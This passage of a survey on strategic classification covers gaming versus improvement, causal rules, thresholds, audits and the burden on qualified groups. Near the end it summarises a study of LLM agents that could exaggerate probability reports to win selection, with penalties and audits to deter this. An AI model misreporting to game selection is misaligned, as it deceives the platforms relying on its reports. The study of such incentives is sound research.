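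This only partly answers the objection, because the guarantee covers averages over all possible draws. Once the college has drawn a threshold, somebody will again just miss it. Zuo and Khalili's procedure also draws a new threshold for each person, so identical applicants can still get different decisions. The college could avoid that by drawing one threshold for all of this year's applicants. Each applicant would have the same chance as before, but the number admitted would depend heavily on a single draw.

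The loss of accuracy varied widely in tests by Zuo and Khalili. They measured it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. For 5,000 simulated borrowers based on American credit scores, they reduced the largest difference in expected outcome between two people, relative to the distance between them, from 4.4 to 0.1. The F1 score fell from 0.986 to 0.975. With data on 18,692 law students, reducing the same measure from 3.2 to 0.56 lowered the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587. Among students who passed the bar exam, the gap between racial groups in the share predicted to pass also rose from 35 to 43 percentage points.

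## Rules that reward real improvement instead of gaming

A borrower who pays off a debt before applying for a loan changes a feature that the lender scores. She also becomes a safer borrower, because she has fewer payments to miss. If the lender treats the change as gaming and raises its threshold to offset it, she has less reason to pay off the debt. A better rule would reward her for paying off the debt but not for moving it into a relative's name.

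### Studying, copying and cheating

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model people as choosing activities, which then determine their features. A student has a fixed amount of time to divide among activities such as studying and copying homework, and the teacher sees only the resulting scores. If the student spends time x_j on activity j, the value of feature i is

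F_i = f_i(Σ α_ji x_j),

where α_ji is the contribution of an hour of activity j to feature i, and f_i is an increasing function that may have diminishing returns. The teacher wants a grading rule under which the student's best use of time is to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow any monotone rule, meaning that better scores never lower the grade and there is always some score worth raising.

Suppose homework is the only graded work, and an hour of studying adds 2 points while an hour of copying adds 3. Forty minutes of copying then adds as many points as an hour of studying, and the student can use the other 20 minutes to copy more, so no monotone rule can make this student study. The teacher has to measure something else, such as a supervised test on which an hour of studying adds 1 point and copying adds nothing. If the test counts for 60% of the grade and homework for 40%, an hour of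 studying adds 1.4 points and an hour of copying adds 1.2, so the student studies.

A grading rule can sometimes get students to study even if they could fake every score. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to both. Studying raises either score more slowly, but if the two scores are weighted equally, it adds 2 points an hour to the grade, while cheating or copying adds 1.5. Assuming constant returns, as these figures do, any weight on the test between one-third and two-thirds works. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, no rule would get students to study, because 24 minutes of each would replace an hour of studying and leave 12 minutes over.

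Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if some monotone rule can induce a given division of effort, a linear rule can too, and an efficient algorithm finds its weights. Their proof uses linear programming duality to show that either some other mix of activities produces the same features in less time, or some set of weights makes the desired activities the best use of time, but not both. However, finding the largest set of approved activities that a teacher can encourage at once is NP-hard in general.

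The theorem assumes that the teacher knows how much each activity contributes to each score, and that these contributions are the same for all students. It applies to graded scores, but Kleinberg and Raghavan left open which rules are best when the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies that case when people may not fully understand the rule or how their features affect one another.

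### Why rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge

A teacher usually knows that studying causes learning, but an employer may be less sure what causes skill. Miller, Milli and Hardt, in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a software company that scores applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. They describe the possibilities with causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect:

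- Skill → contributions: skilled programmers contribute more, but contributing doesn't make anyone more skilled. Rewarding contributions encourages gaming.
- Contributions → skill: people learn by contributing. Rewarding contributions encourages improvement.

Skill and contributions can be correlated in the same way in both cases, so data on past applicants may not show which graph is right.

Miller and colleagues proved this. Suppose a procedure could take past data and a cost function, and either return a rule that raises the average label or report that none exists. To find out whether A causes B or B causes A, for two variables known to be connected, one can treat B as the label, set the cost of changing A to zero, and make the cost of every other change prohibitively high. If the procedure returns a rule, A causes B. If it reports that none exists, B causes A. Repeating this for every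 connected pair reveals the direction of causation in each, which observational data generally can't do. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average, which holds in a broad family of models.

Miller and colleagues say their result does not prove that the task is hard in itself. A rule can encourage real improvement even if it uses a feature that has no causal effect. For example, a high exam score doesn't cause knowledge, but if learning the material is the easiest way to raise the score, a rule based only on the score will encourage learning. A designer therefore has to know how hard each action is for people, as well as the causal graph.

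### Published rules as experiments

A decision maker can learn what causes the outcome by changing the rule and observing the results. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, present this as a way around Miller and colleagues' result, which concerns passive observation. In their model, the outcome is a weighted sum of features, some of which may be hidden, plus noise. Effort lowers a person's utility in proportion to its square. Under these assumptions, the average outcome changes linearly with the weights in the published rule.

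With d visible features, the decision maker can therefore find the rule that improves outcomes most by testing d + 1 rules. The first ignores every feature and provides a baseline. Each of the others rewards a single feature, and the decision maker measures how much it raises or lowers the average outcome from that baseline. The best rule of a given overall size has weights proportional to these changes. The decision maker doesn't need to know what people did to change their features, and can test the rules at the same time on different groups.

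Shavit and colleagues distinguish three aims. The first is better outcomes. The second is accurate prediction, measured by the squared difference between score and outcome after people have responded. The third is recovering the causal parameters, so that the weights in the rule equal the true effects of the features.

In their example of a conflict between the aims, a car insurer can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving directly reduce accidents. People who buy a new car drive more defensively to protect it. Minivan drivers are often careful parents, but buying a minivan doesn't make anyone more careful. Learning to ride a motorcycle teaches people about the road but also makes them more reckless, and the second effect is larger.

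| Feature rewarded | Better outcomes | Accurate prediction | Causal parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | helps | harms, because existing owners are no safer | wrong |
| Driving a minivan | no effect | may help | wrong |
| Motorcycle licence | harms | harms | right |

In the example, rewarding each feature alone would change average safety by 2, 0 and −1. An insurer that wants safer drivers should therefore reward car ownership and not the licence, even though, of the two, only the licence directly affects accidents.

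The conflict arises because defensive driving is hidden. Shavit and colleagues write that if all features are visible, the true causal weights satisfy all three aims. That claim seems too strong for the aim of improving outcomes. By their own formula, the rule that improves outcomes most gives extra weight to features that respond more to effort. Suppose two features matter equally, but an hour of effort moves one of them twice as far as the other. A rule with the true weights then achieves about 86% of the greatest possible improvement.

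Accuracy and improvement can conflict even without hidden features. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) analyses a chain in which a cause affects the outcome and the outcome affects a symptom. If the symptom reveals the outcome almost perfectly, every highly accurate rule must rely on the symptom and therefore produces almost no improvement. A rule that rewards only the cause produces the most improvement but predicts less accurately.

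When all features are visible, experiments can also help recover the causal parameters. If two features nearly always rise together in the original data, a regression can't separate their effects. In Shavit and colleagues' method, the decision-maker first estimates how people respond to rewards for each feature, then publishes the rule that makes the features vary in the most informative way, and then runs the regression. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) also recovers causal effects from people's responses. It warns against relying on ordinary retraining for accuracy, because in some settings the stable rule that retraining leads to has the largest prediction error of any rule.

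During these experiments, the decision maker predicts less accurately and has to wait for the outcomes each time. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend them for outcomes that arrive quickly, such as short-term repayment, rather than for slow ones, such as long-term professional success. Some of the test rules may also do harm. The insurer would have to pay some customers to get motorcycle licences in order to learn that the licences make them less safe on balance.

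### Raising the average quality of a population

*Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) studies which rule raises average quality most when the decision maker already knows how quality depends on the features but the rule can use only the visible ones. Suppose quality depends equally on creativity, practical experience and grades, but a college can see only the last two. Among linear rules that give a continuous score, the best one keeps the true weights of the visible features, so it rewards experience and grades equally. The distribution of applicants doesn't matter, because every applicant gains from each extra point.

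A threshold gives only people close to it a reason to change. Suppose a college's applicants all lack practical experience, and their grades span a range 20 times as wide as the largest change any of them is willing to make. A threshold on the sum of experience and grades then motivates only a small group near the cut-off. A threshold on experience alone, set just within reach, motivates everybody and raises average quality at least 20 times as much. But everybody also passes, so a college with limited places couldn't use this rule to choose among applicants.

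Finding the best threshold rule means searching for places where many people fall just short of acceptance, and similar problems are known to be hard. Haghtalab and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that achieves at least a quarter of the greatest possible gain, provided that people's features contain some random noise and a separate tool is available to find dense regions in the data.

### Where to set the threshold when changes are partly real

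*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues) assumes that a score someone has raised is as good as one they started with. It proves that, under this assumption and with a single score, the most accurate threshold lies between the one that ignores people's responses and the one that treats every response as gaming.

Suppose a college applicant's chance of being qualified follows an S-shaped logistic curve, rising from 12% at a score of 0.4 to 50% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.6. Applicants can again raise their scores by up to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone who raises their score stops at 0.5, where they have only a 50% chance of being qualified, and the college misjudges about 14% of applicants. With a threshold of 0.7, it misjudges about 4%, partly because it turns away people who would probably have become qualified under a slightly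 lower threshold. The best threshold is about 0.65, where the college misjudges just under 3%.

The decision maker has to estimate how the chance of being qualified varies with the features. If it can't do this reliably, Shrivastava and colleagues recommend the rule that treats all changes as gaming. They proved that this rule is never less accurate than the one that ignores people's responses, but the guarantee covers only accuracy. The stricter threshold may leave fewer people qualified, as in the original college example.

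A stricter threshold can also increase improvement if people have to choose between gaming and improving. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies when a firm that anticipates gaming can steer people towards improvement. Suppose faking a certificate costs an applicant 0.2 and adds 0.1 to the visible score, while taking a course costs 0.6 and adds 0.3 to the true score. Applicants can do both, and admission is worth 1.

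| True score at the start | Response to a threshold of 0.5 | Response to a threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | course and faking, still unqualified | none |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | course | course and faking, now qualified |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | course | course |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | faking, still unqualified | course |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | none needed | faking, already qualified |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the share of applicants misjudged from 20% to zero and increases the share who end up qualified from 70% to 80%. The higher threshold works because applicants can raise their scores only slightly by faking. If they could fake any score for less than the price of the course, nobody would take the course under either threshold.

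### Making improvement pay over several rounds

When gaming takes less effort per point than improvement and has no limit, a single threshold always leads people to game. Repeated decisions can change this because people keep some of what they learn but have to fake their score again each time. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) study a ladder of levels with rising thresholds and rewards. People are promoted if they reach the next threshold and relegated if they fall below the current one.

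Let c⁺ be the cost of a unit of improvement and c⁻ the cost of a unit of gaming. A share γ of a person's skill survives to the next round, and the person values next round's rewards and costs at a fraction β of today's. Improving now saves some effort next round, so the effective cost of a unit of improvement is (1 − βγ)c⁺. If β and γ are both 0.8, this is 0.36c⁺. If c⁻ is below the effective cost of improvement, people never improve, whatever the thresholds. If c⁻ is above it, a suitable ladder of thresholds may lead them to improve.

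The model also assumes that promotion makes people better, as when a good exam result brings a student more attention from the teacher. Each level above the first adds δ to a person's skill in every round. When a person at level l has skill δ(l − 1)/(1 − γ), this boost exactly replaces the skill that fades each round, and Huang and colleagues put the thresholds at these points. With γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.5 apart. If they were closer together, people could game their way up and rely on the boost to raise their skill, while wider gaps would force people to keep working just to stay at their level.

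Huang and colleagues proved that this ladder can lead people to any level of skill through honest effort alone, provided that the rewards are large enough and gaming isn't too easy. With β and γ at 0.8, gaming must take at least 48% as much effort as improvement. Reaching any level also depends on the boost, which grows with each promotion. Without it, no ladder can sustain skill above a certain level. A growing boost seems plausible for students who move into better classes, but less so for borrowers who move from a credit card to a mortgage.

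The design is also sensitive to small errors in the decision maker's beliefs about people. In simulations by Huang and colleagues that started from American credit scores, overestimating by 10% how much skill people retain led everyone to game the rule and reduced the decision maker's payoff by 82%. Overestimating people's patience by 10% reduced it by 33%. Underestimating either by 10% barely reduced the payoff, so a cautious designer should assume that people forget quickly and care mostly about the present.

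Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, leave out the boost and make each test result partly random. The classifier may abstain when unsure, which leaves the person at the same level. They compare a person who never games with one who never improves, each choosing the best immediate action from those that remain. If the steps between thresholds are small enough, the person who never games can do better in the long run, mostly staying near the top level, while the other's skill falls to zero.

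In the main simulation, however, improvement cost only 7% more than gaming (0.80 against 0.75 per unit), and the proof's condition fails when gaming costs much less than improvement. The proofs also assume that people look only one step ahead. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to approximate the best far-sighted strategy and found that it could involve more improvement than gaming, especially when the steps were small.

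### If nobody knows which features are causal

The main objection to rules that reward improvement is that a decision maker rarely knows which changes have real effects. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume the decision maker knows this, as do Haghtalab and colleagues. The multi-level designs assume the decision maker knows how much effort or money gaming and improvement take. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) gives a learning method that accounts for changes in both features and outcomes. Its model divides the features into causal and non-causal ones.

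*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that the division between causal and non-causal features can be meaningless. People often change a visible feature by changing something hidden that may or may not affect the outcome. An exam score can rise because a student learned the material or cheated, so the score is neither causal nor non-causal in itself. The effort model avoids this problem because it is based on which activities are worthwhile, but it requires the decision maker to know how every activity affects every feature.

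Shrivastava and colleagues reply that their method needs no list of causal features, but it still relies on their assumption about raised scores. That assumption is a causal claim about all the features at once, and it would be wrong for the faked certificates above. Their experiments can't test the assumption because they used it to generate the new labels.

Shavit and colleagues' reply is stronger because it replaces the assumption with a measurement, at least where outcomes arrive quickly and the decision maker can try several rules. The measurement covers only the average effect of each rule, so an employer can't use it to tell which applicants learned something and which merely looked better. To find out, the employer would have to check individual cases, for instance through audits. Under some conditions, audits can also lead people to improve instead of gaming the rule.

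## Scoring rules and audits that make honesty pay

An employer can audit applicants to find out which of them really have the skills they list. It can also discourage false claims by giving less weight to the features that are easiest to fake. Both approaches require the employer to keep a promise, because once applicants have responded honestly, it would rather give those features more weight and save the cost of the audits.

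### Underweighting a feature on purpose

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies decisions that are a matter of degree, such as an interest rate or a search ranking. The decision maker wants the decision to match each person's true quality q, but sees only a feature x that people can inflate. People inflate it in proportion to the weight b that the decision rule gives it, so x = q + bg, where g is the person's ease of gaming. This ease varies because, for example, some website owners have more money or skill to spend on improving their search ranking.

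A linear rule gives the result a + bx, where a is a constant. Its error for one person is

a + b(q + bg) − q = a − (1 − b)q + b²g.

Suppose q and g are independent and each has a variance of 1. If the decision maker sets a so that the errors average zero, the mean squared error is

(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real quality, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming.

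| How the decision maker chooses the weight | Weight b | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feature | 0 | 1 |
| Trains once on honest data | 1 | 1 |
| Retrains until the rule is stable | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A rule trained on honest data is therefore no better here than giving everyone the same result. Retraining helps a great deal. When people respond to a weight of b, a regression on the new data gives a weight of 1/(1 + b²). Repeated retraining therefore moves the weight from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and it eventually settles at 0.68. A decision maker can do better still by accounting for gaming when choosing a weight to commit to.

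A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the data it produces, so lowering it slightly does almost no harm in that respect. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. At 0.59, the loss that would remain even with the best use of the data falls from 0.32 to 0.26. Because 0.59 isn't the best weight for that data, the actual loss is 0.03 higher, at 0.29. If the cost of gaming rises with the square of the change people make, that cost also falls by about a quarter, a benefit the loss doesn't include.

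The 0.59 weight is hard to maintain because, once people have responded to it, a regression on their data gives a weight of 0.74. A lender that switched to 0.74 would reduce its loss to 0.26 for one round, but people would then game more. Competition makes the promise to use 0.59 harder to keep, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage. Frankel and Kartik therefore see the stable rule as a prediction for competitive markets, and suggest that admissions become less accurate as more colleges compete.

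Underweighting helps in this model because people differ in how much they game. If everyone's score rose by the same amount, the decision maker could subtract the rise, as in the earlier regression example. The advice can reverse if ease of gaming is itself valuable. A college might think that students who are good at preparing for a test will also do well in college courses. In the example above, if ease of gaming makes up more than about 38% of what the college wants to predict and quality makes up the rest, the college should give the test more weight than retraining would.

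Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun (2021), in *Testing under Information Manipulation*, studied a decision maker who commits to a standard of evidence for passing or failing people. Suppose the commitment influences unqualified people more than qualified ones. The best standard is then stricter than the evidence later justifies if most people are probably unqualified, and more lenient if most are probably qualified. These results reverse if the commitment influences qualified people more.

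### Scores that hide their ingredients

A credit-scoring company can partly solve the commitment problem for lenders. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) models a company that combines several features into one score and shows the lender only that score. If the company underweights a feature that people can easily game, such as how much of their credit limit they use, the lender can't undo this because it doesn't see the feature separately.

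The lender can still adjust its response to the score as a whole, so if every score understated the differences between borrowers, the lender would scale them back up. The company therefore needs a score that the lender is willing to use without adjusting, which it gets by underweighting some features and overweighting others. With only one feature, a linear score has no advantage, because the lender can work out the feature from it.

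In Ball's main example, two features are equally accurate measures of quality when nobody games them. The table shows the case where the standard deviation of ease of gaming across people is twice as large for the second feature as for the first.

| Arrangement | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Lender sees only the score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
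| Lender commits to a decision rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

Hiding the features shifts weight to the first one, as the theory predicts, but it barely improves accuracy. The loss would be 0.333 if nobody gamed, and even full commitment recovers only about 5% of the additional loss that gaming causes. The gain can be larger in other cases, but one can infer little about its size from the direction of the adjustment.

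Randomizing the score doesn't help in this model. People care only about their expected decision, so a random score with the same average leads to the same gaming and adds error. Randomness can remove the reason to game when the outcome is simply acceptance or rejection.

### Features that people can withhold but not forge

Applicants to American colleges can often choose whether to submit scores from the SAT, the ACT or both. They can't forge a score, but they can leave out a bad one. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, studied this kind of gaming, in which people can freely withhold features. Withholding is a problem only if some applicants lack a score for innocent reasons, because otherwise the college could reject anyone who left it out.

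Suppose 10% of applicants took only the ACT, did well and are qualified. Another 20% did well on the ACT but badly on the SAT, and are unqualified. If the college accepts people who submit only a high ACT score, the unqualified group will leave out their SAT scores and get in too. The college can either accept both groups and misjudge 20% of applicants, or reject both and misjudge 10%.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a rule truthful if withholding features never improves a person's result. They show that the decision maker loses nothing by considering only truthful rules, because it can replace any other rule with a truthful one that gives each person the best result they could have obtained by withholding features under the original.

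They also proved that every truthful rule is equivalent to a set of tests in which an applicant gets in by passing any one. Each test uses certain features and rejects anyone who lacks any of those features. For example, a college might accept applicants with a high enough SAT score, as well as those with a somewhat lower SAT score and excellent grades.

If the college knows how common each combination of features is and how often people with it are qualified, it can find the best rule by solving a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms do quickly. Each combination is a point in a network. The algorithm divides the points into accepted and rejected ones with as few mistakes as possible, while ensuring that no rejected person can reach an accepted point by leaving something out. Finding the best rule was NP-hard for the distance-like costs in the founding model. The task is much easier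 here because withholding is free and people can only remove features, not add them.

The minimum-cut method does badly with many features and a limited sample, because most new applicants have combinations it has never seen. Krishnaswamy and colleagues therefore developed two other methods:

- Hill-climbing trains a set of tests in turn. It fits each test to the people whom all the other tests reject, and repeats this until the number of mistakes stops falling.
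- Incentive-compatible logistic regression codes every feature as zero or more, counts a missing feature as zero and allows no negative weights. Leaving something out can then never raise a score. To use a feature that counts against people, such as missed payments, the lender can reverse it so that a clean record earns points and a blank earns none.

They tested these methods on credit data from four countries, after balancing the data so that half the cases were positive and removing 20% of the values at random. The ordinary method in the table below is a logistic regression that replaces a missing number with the average and a missing category with the most common one, so applicants whose true value is worse than the replacement can benefit by leaving it out. Both methods used all the features, with numbers converted into categories.

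| Data | Ordinary method, honest applicants | Ordinary method, strategic applicants | Truthful logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

The truthful rule was at most 3 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary rule applied to honest applicants. When simulated applicants withheld whatever hurt them, the ordinary rule did little better than chance in Poland and Taiwan. These figures depend on applicants knowing the rule and finding the best features to withhold. With only four features, the ordinary rule was sometimes as accurate as the truthful rules even against strategic applicants, because the values it filled in for withheld features happened to count against them.

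All these methods need honestly reported training data. Truthful rules can also disadvantage people who lack data rather than withhold it, such as immigrants without a credit history. Krishnaswamy and colleagues consider this partly unavoidable, since a truthful rule that accepted an empty application would have to accept everyone.

### Audits as a price on faking

Truthful rules of this kind don't work when people can invent a feature, but the decision maker may be able to check what they claim. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a firm that chooses both a linear scoring rule and an audit policy. The policy sets a probability of detection, p, for each feature that people can fake, and it sets how badly off people are when caught. The stakes, Δ, are how much worse off a person is when caught than when accepted, including both the lost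 acceptance and any penalty.

In their example, a loan applicant needs one more point to be accepted. She can raise her income, earn a credential, or lie about her income or assets. Acceptance is worth 1 and the penalty for being caught lying is also 1, so an applicant who is caught loses 2. If the probability of being caught is p, lying adds an expected loss of 2p to the effort of faking.

| Way to gain the point | Effort | Total cost at p = 0.05 | Total cost at p = 0.4 |
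|---|---|---|---|
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

She fakes her assets when there is little auditing but earns the credential when there is more, even if nothing else about her situation changes. A model that includes only effort and causal effects would predict the same behaviour in both cases, so the decision maker also needs to know how likely people are to be caught faking and what happens to them if they are.

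Faking assets saves the applicant 0.4 compared with earning the credential. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call this saving the rent, D, and prove that an audit deters faking exactly when

p × Δ ≥ D.

A detection probability of 0.2 is therefore enough for assets, and 0.15 is enough for income. If honest improvement costs more than acceptance is worth, the rent is instead everything the applicant would gain by faking. For assets that gain is 0.8, so deterring her takes a detection probability of 0.4, and the audit leads her to give up rather than improve.

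The scoring rule also affects how much auditing the firm needs. If assets counted for twice as much and the applicant were still one point short, she could gain the point with half the exaggeration. Faking would then take an effort of 0.1, and the firm would need a detection probability of 0.25. In return, the firm could keep using a feature that predicts well among honest people, instead of having to underweight or drop it.

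Audits are most valuable when qualified applicants already have the highest possible score and others find it worthwhile to fake that score to be accepted, so the firm can't separate the two groups by raising the threshold. The college didn't need audits because it could demand a higher score.

### Why more auditing can make things worse

Audits sometimes flag honest people. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified and the other half can get in only by faking, which takes an effort of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and the stakes are 2, as before, and audits flag an honest applicant one-tenth as often as a faker. At a detection probability of 0.3, unqualified applicants still fake, and the firm makes the right decision in about 64% of cases. At 0.4, they stop faking and accuracy rises to 98%. At 0.8, accuracy falls to 96%, because nobody is left to deter and the extra audits only flag honest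 people. If the stakes and the rate of false flags are high enough, qualified people stop applying too.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that a firm should usually audit just enough to deter faking. If people differ in how much they would lose by being caught, it may be best to audit even less. With a detection probability of 0.2, someone who would gain 0.4 by faking is deterred only if they would lose at least 2 by being caught. Deterring people with less to lose may cost more than it is worth, so a good audit policy may leave some fraud.

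Applicants respond only to the product of the detection probability p and the stakes Δ, so p = 0.4 with Δ = 2 deters as much as p = 0.04 with Δ = 20. The second combination lets a firm pay for fewer checks and wrongly reject fewer good applicants. A firm that doesn't bear the harm to falsely accused people will therefore choose the harshest penalty the law allows.

A social planner also counts the harm to people who are wrongly flagged. In the example above, 2% of applicants are wrongly flagged with the milder penalty and 0.2% with the harsher one. But if the harm to each person grows with the square of the stakes, it is 100 times as great with the harsher penalty, so the total harm is ten times as great. With harm of this form, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on how tempting it is to fake, so when faking becomes more tempting, the planner should increase detection instead of the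 penalty.

### When choosing what to audit is hard

Auditing one feature may only lead people to fake another. Suppose a lender can check only a limited number of documents often enough to deter faking, and each group of applicants can fake either of two documents. Checking only one of a group's two documents deters nobody in that group. The lender therefore has to find the set of documents that includes both options for as many groups as possible.

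Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that this is the same as densest k-subgraph, the problem of choosing the k points in a network with the most links among them. Allocating audits is therefore NP-hard in general. The difficulty comes from having many features to check. With a small fixed number of features, the computation stays manageable even with many applicants.

The result also depends on the limit on total inspections. If the lender pays for each unit of inspection and can buy as much as it wants, an efficient algorithm can find the best policy by exploiting the fact that checking one document then makes checking the other more worthwhile. This algorithm is known to work when the lender values only deterrence. If the lender also values catching people who continue to fake, nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm exists.

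The model assumes that the firm announces its audit policy and sticks to it, and that a small lie is as easy to detect as a large one. If larger lies are easier to detect, people may do better by spreading a lie over several features. Suppose the chance of detection is 0.4 times the square of the exaggeration. A full point of exaggeration on one feature then has a 40% chance of detection, while half a point on each of two features has only a 19% chance.

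### Auditing people instead of features

Earlier models of audits were about which people to check. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik studied a decision maker who can inspect some agents and corrects any false reports found. Agents face no further penalty, so in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's terms the stakes are only the value of acceptance. In the loan example, this would halve the stakes to 1 and double the detection probability needed for assets to 0.4.

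Estornell and colleagues found that the best audit policy is simple when everyone above a score threshold is accepted, but that a good policy is harder to find when only the k highest scorers are accepted. Even checking whether any policy can make everyone report truthfully is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem like 3SAT. This holds with only two agents and evenly distributed features, although the check becomes manageable for some common scoring functions when the decision uses a threshold.

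In a later model, from 2023, Estornell, Chen and colleagues add fines and study how to steer people from misreporting towards real improvement. As Ebrahimi and Franceschetti describe it, a decision maker may do well to spend part of its audit budget on subsidising improvement. The subsidy would help applicants for whom acceptance isn't worth what it takes to improve, since audits alone only make them give up.

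A limited number of places also creates a problem for scoring rules that reward accurate reports. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Honesty minimises the expected penalty, but exaggerating a probability by 0.1 raises the expected penalty by only 0.01, which is small compared with the benefit of winning a place. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines this problem for AI agents that compete for selection, focusing on those that would miss the cutoff with an honest report but could pass it with a false one. A false report was the most profitable choice in every case without a penalty, and in 28% of cases with a Brier penalty. A mechanism that combines audited scoring with an offset for the benefit of selection reduced this share to zero, provided that the platform set the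 offset correctly. These figures come from calculating the most profitable report, so they don't show how often AI agents would exaggerate in practice.

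## Who bears the cost of rules hardened against gaming

A stricter threshold keeps out more gamers, but it also makes qualified people spend money or effort on a result they would otherwise get for nothing. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this effect by the social burden, which is the minimum cost of getting accepted, averaged over all qualified people.

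In the college example, a qualified applicant with a score x below the threshold t needs to spend 5(t − x) to reach it. Qualified scores run evenly from 0.5 to 1, so the social burden is

5(t − 0.5)².

This burden is zero at a threshold of 0.5, 0.05 at 0.6 and 0.2 at 0.7. Over the same range, the share of applicants the college misjudges falls linearly from 20% to zero. Each increase of 0.1 in the threshold therefore removes the same number of mistakes, but the second adds three times as much burden on qualified applicants as the first.

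Milli and colleagues proved that the conflict between accuracy and burden is general, provided that features indicating a higher chance of being qualified always take more effort to reach and that moving to features indicating a lower chance takes none. Every rule then accepts the same people as some threshold on that chance. If nobody responded to the rule, the most accurate threshold would be 50%. A lower threshold only admits more people who are probably unqualified, so any rule that is more accurate than the 50% threshold once people respond must be stricter, which puts a greater burden on qualified people. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the most accurate threshold, and it burdens qualified people more than any less strict threshold does.

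Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a threshold between the two extremes. They also suggest that a decision maker might drop a feature that is expensive for applicants and adds little accuracy. For example, a university could stop requiring standardised tests that cost applicants hundreds of dollars. Their analysis covers only gaming, and they accept that a burden may be justified if it leads unqualified people to improve.

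### When one group pays more to move

In the earlier college example, applicants fall into two equal groups. Raising a score costs one group 5 per unit and the other 10, so members of the high-cost group raise their scores by at most 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, the college rejects the high-cost applicants who start between 0.5 and 0.6, and these are 20% of that group's qualified members. It rejects no qualified members of the low-cost group.

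The social burden is 0.4 on the high-cost group and 0.2 on the low-cost group. Yet qualified members of the high-cost group actually spend less, an average of 0.1 each compared with 0.2, because those who would have to spend the most give up. Measuring actual spending would therefore make the high-cost group look better off, which is a good reason to measure what people would need to spend to be accepted.

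| Threshold | Low-cost group: unqualified members admitted | High-cost group: qualified members rejected | Burden on low-cost group | Burden on high-cost group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | none | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 10% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | none | 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The college misjudges 5% of all applicants at each of these thresholds, so in this example it loses no accuracy by choosing 0.6, which is clearly the best of them for qualified applicants.

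Hu and colleagues proved that the pattern of mistakes in the table is general when the decision maker must use one rule for both groups. Whatever weight it gives to each kind of mistake, any sensible threshold wrongly admits only members of the low-cost group and wrongly rejects only members of the high-cost group. The same holds for several features if costs are linear. The college's indifference between thresholds is a special case. If each extra point costs more than the last, the strictest of these thresholds becomes the most accurate, and if each costs less, the most lenient one does. (This assumes evenly spread scores, groups of equal size, equal weight on both mistakes and costs in one group that are a fixed multiple of the other's.)

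If one group's costs are κ times the other's and their qualified members have the same features, the gap in burden is κ − 1 times the low-cost group's burden, so it widens as the threshold rises. Milli and colleagues also found that the gap widens with the threshold when costs are equal but qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. For instance, an employer may treat grammatical errors in an application as carelessness, but careful non-native speakers may make them too.

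They looked for such a difference in 301,536 American credit scores, counting a borrower as qualified if they never fell 90 or more days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Assuming that each extra point costs the same, Milli and colleagues calculated that raising the lending threshold always widens the gap in burden, and widens it faster if points cost Black borrowers more. The difference in scores was observed, but the size of the burden depends entirely on the assumed costs because the data don't include what borrowers spent.

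### How a subsidy can leave both groups worse off

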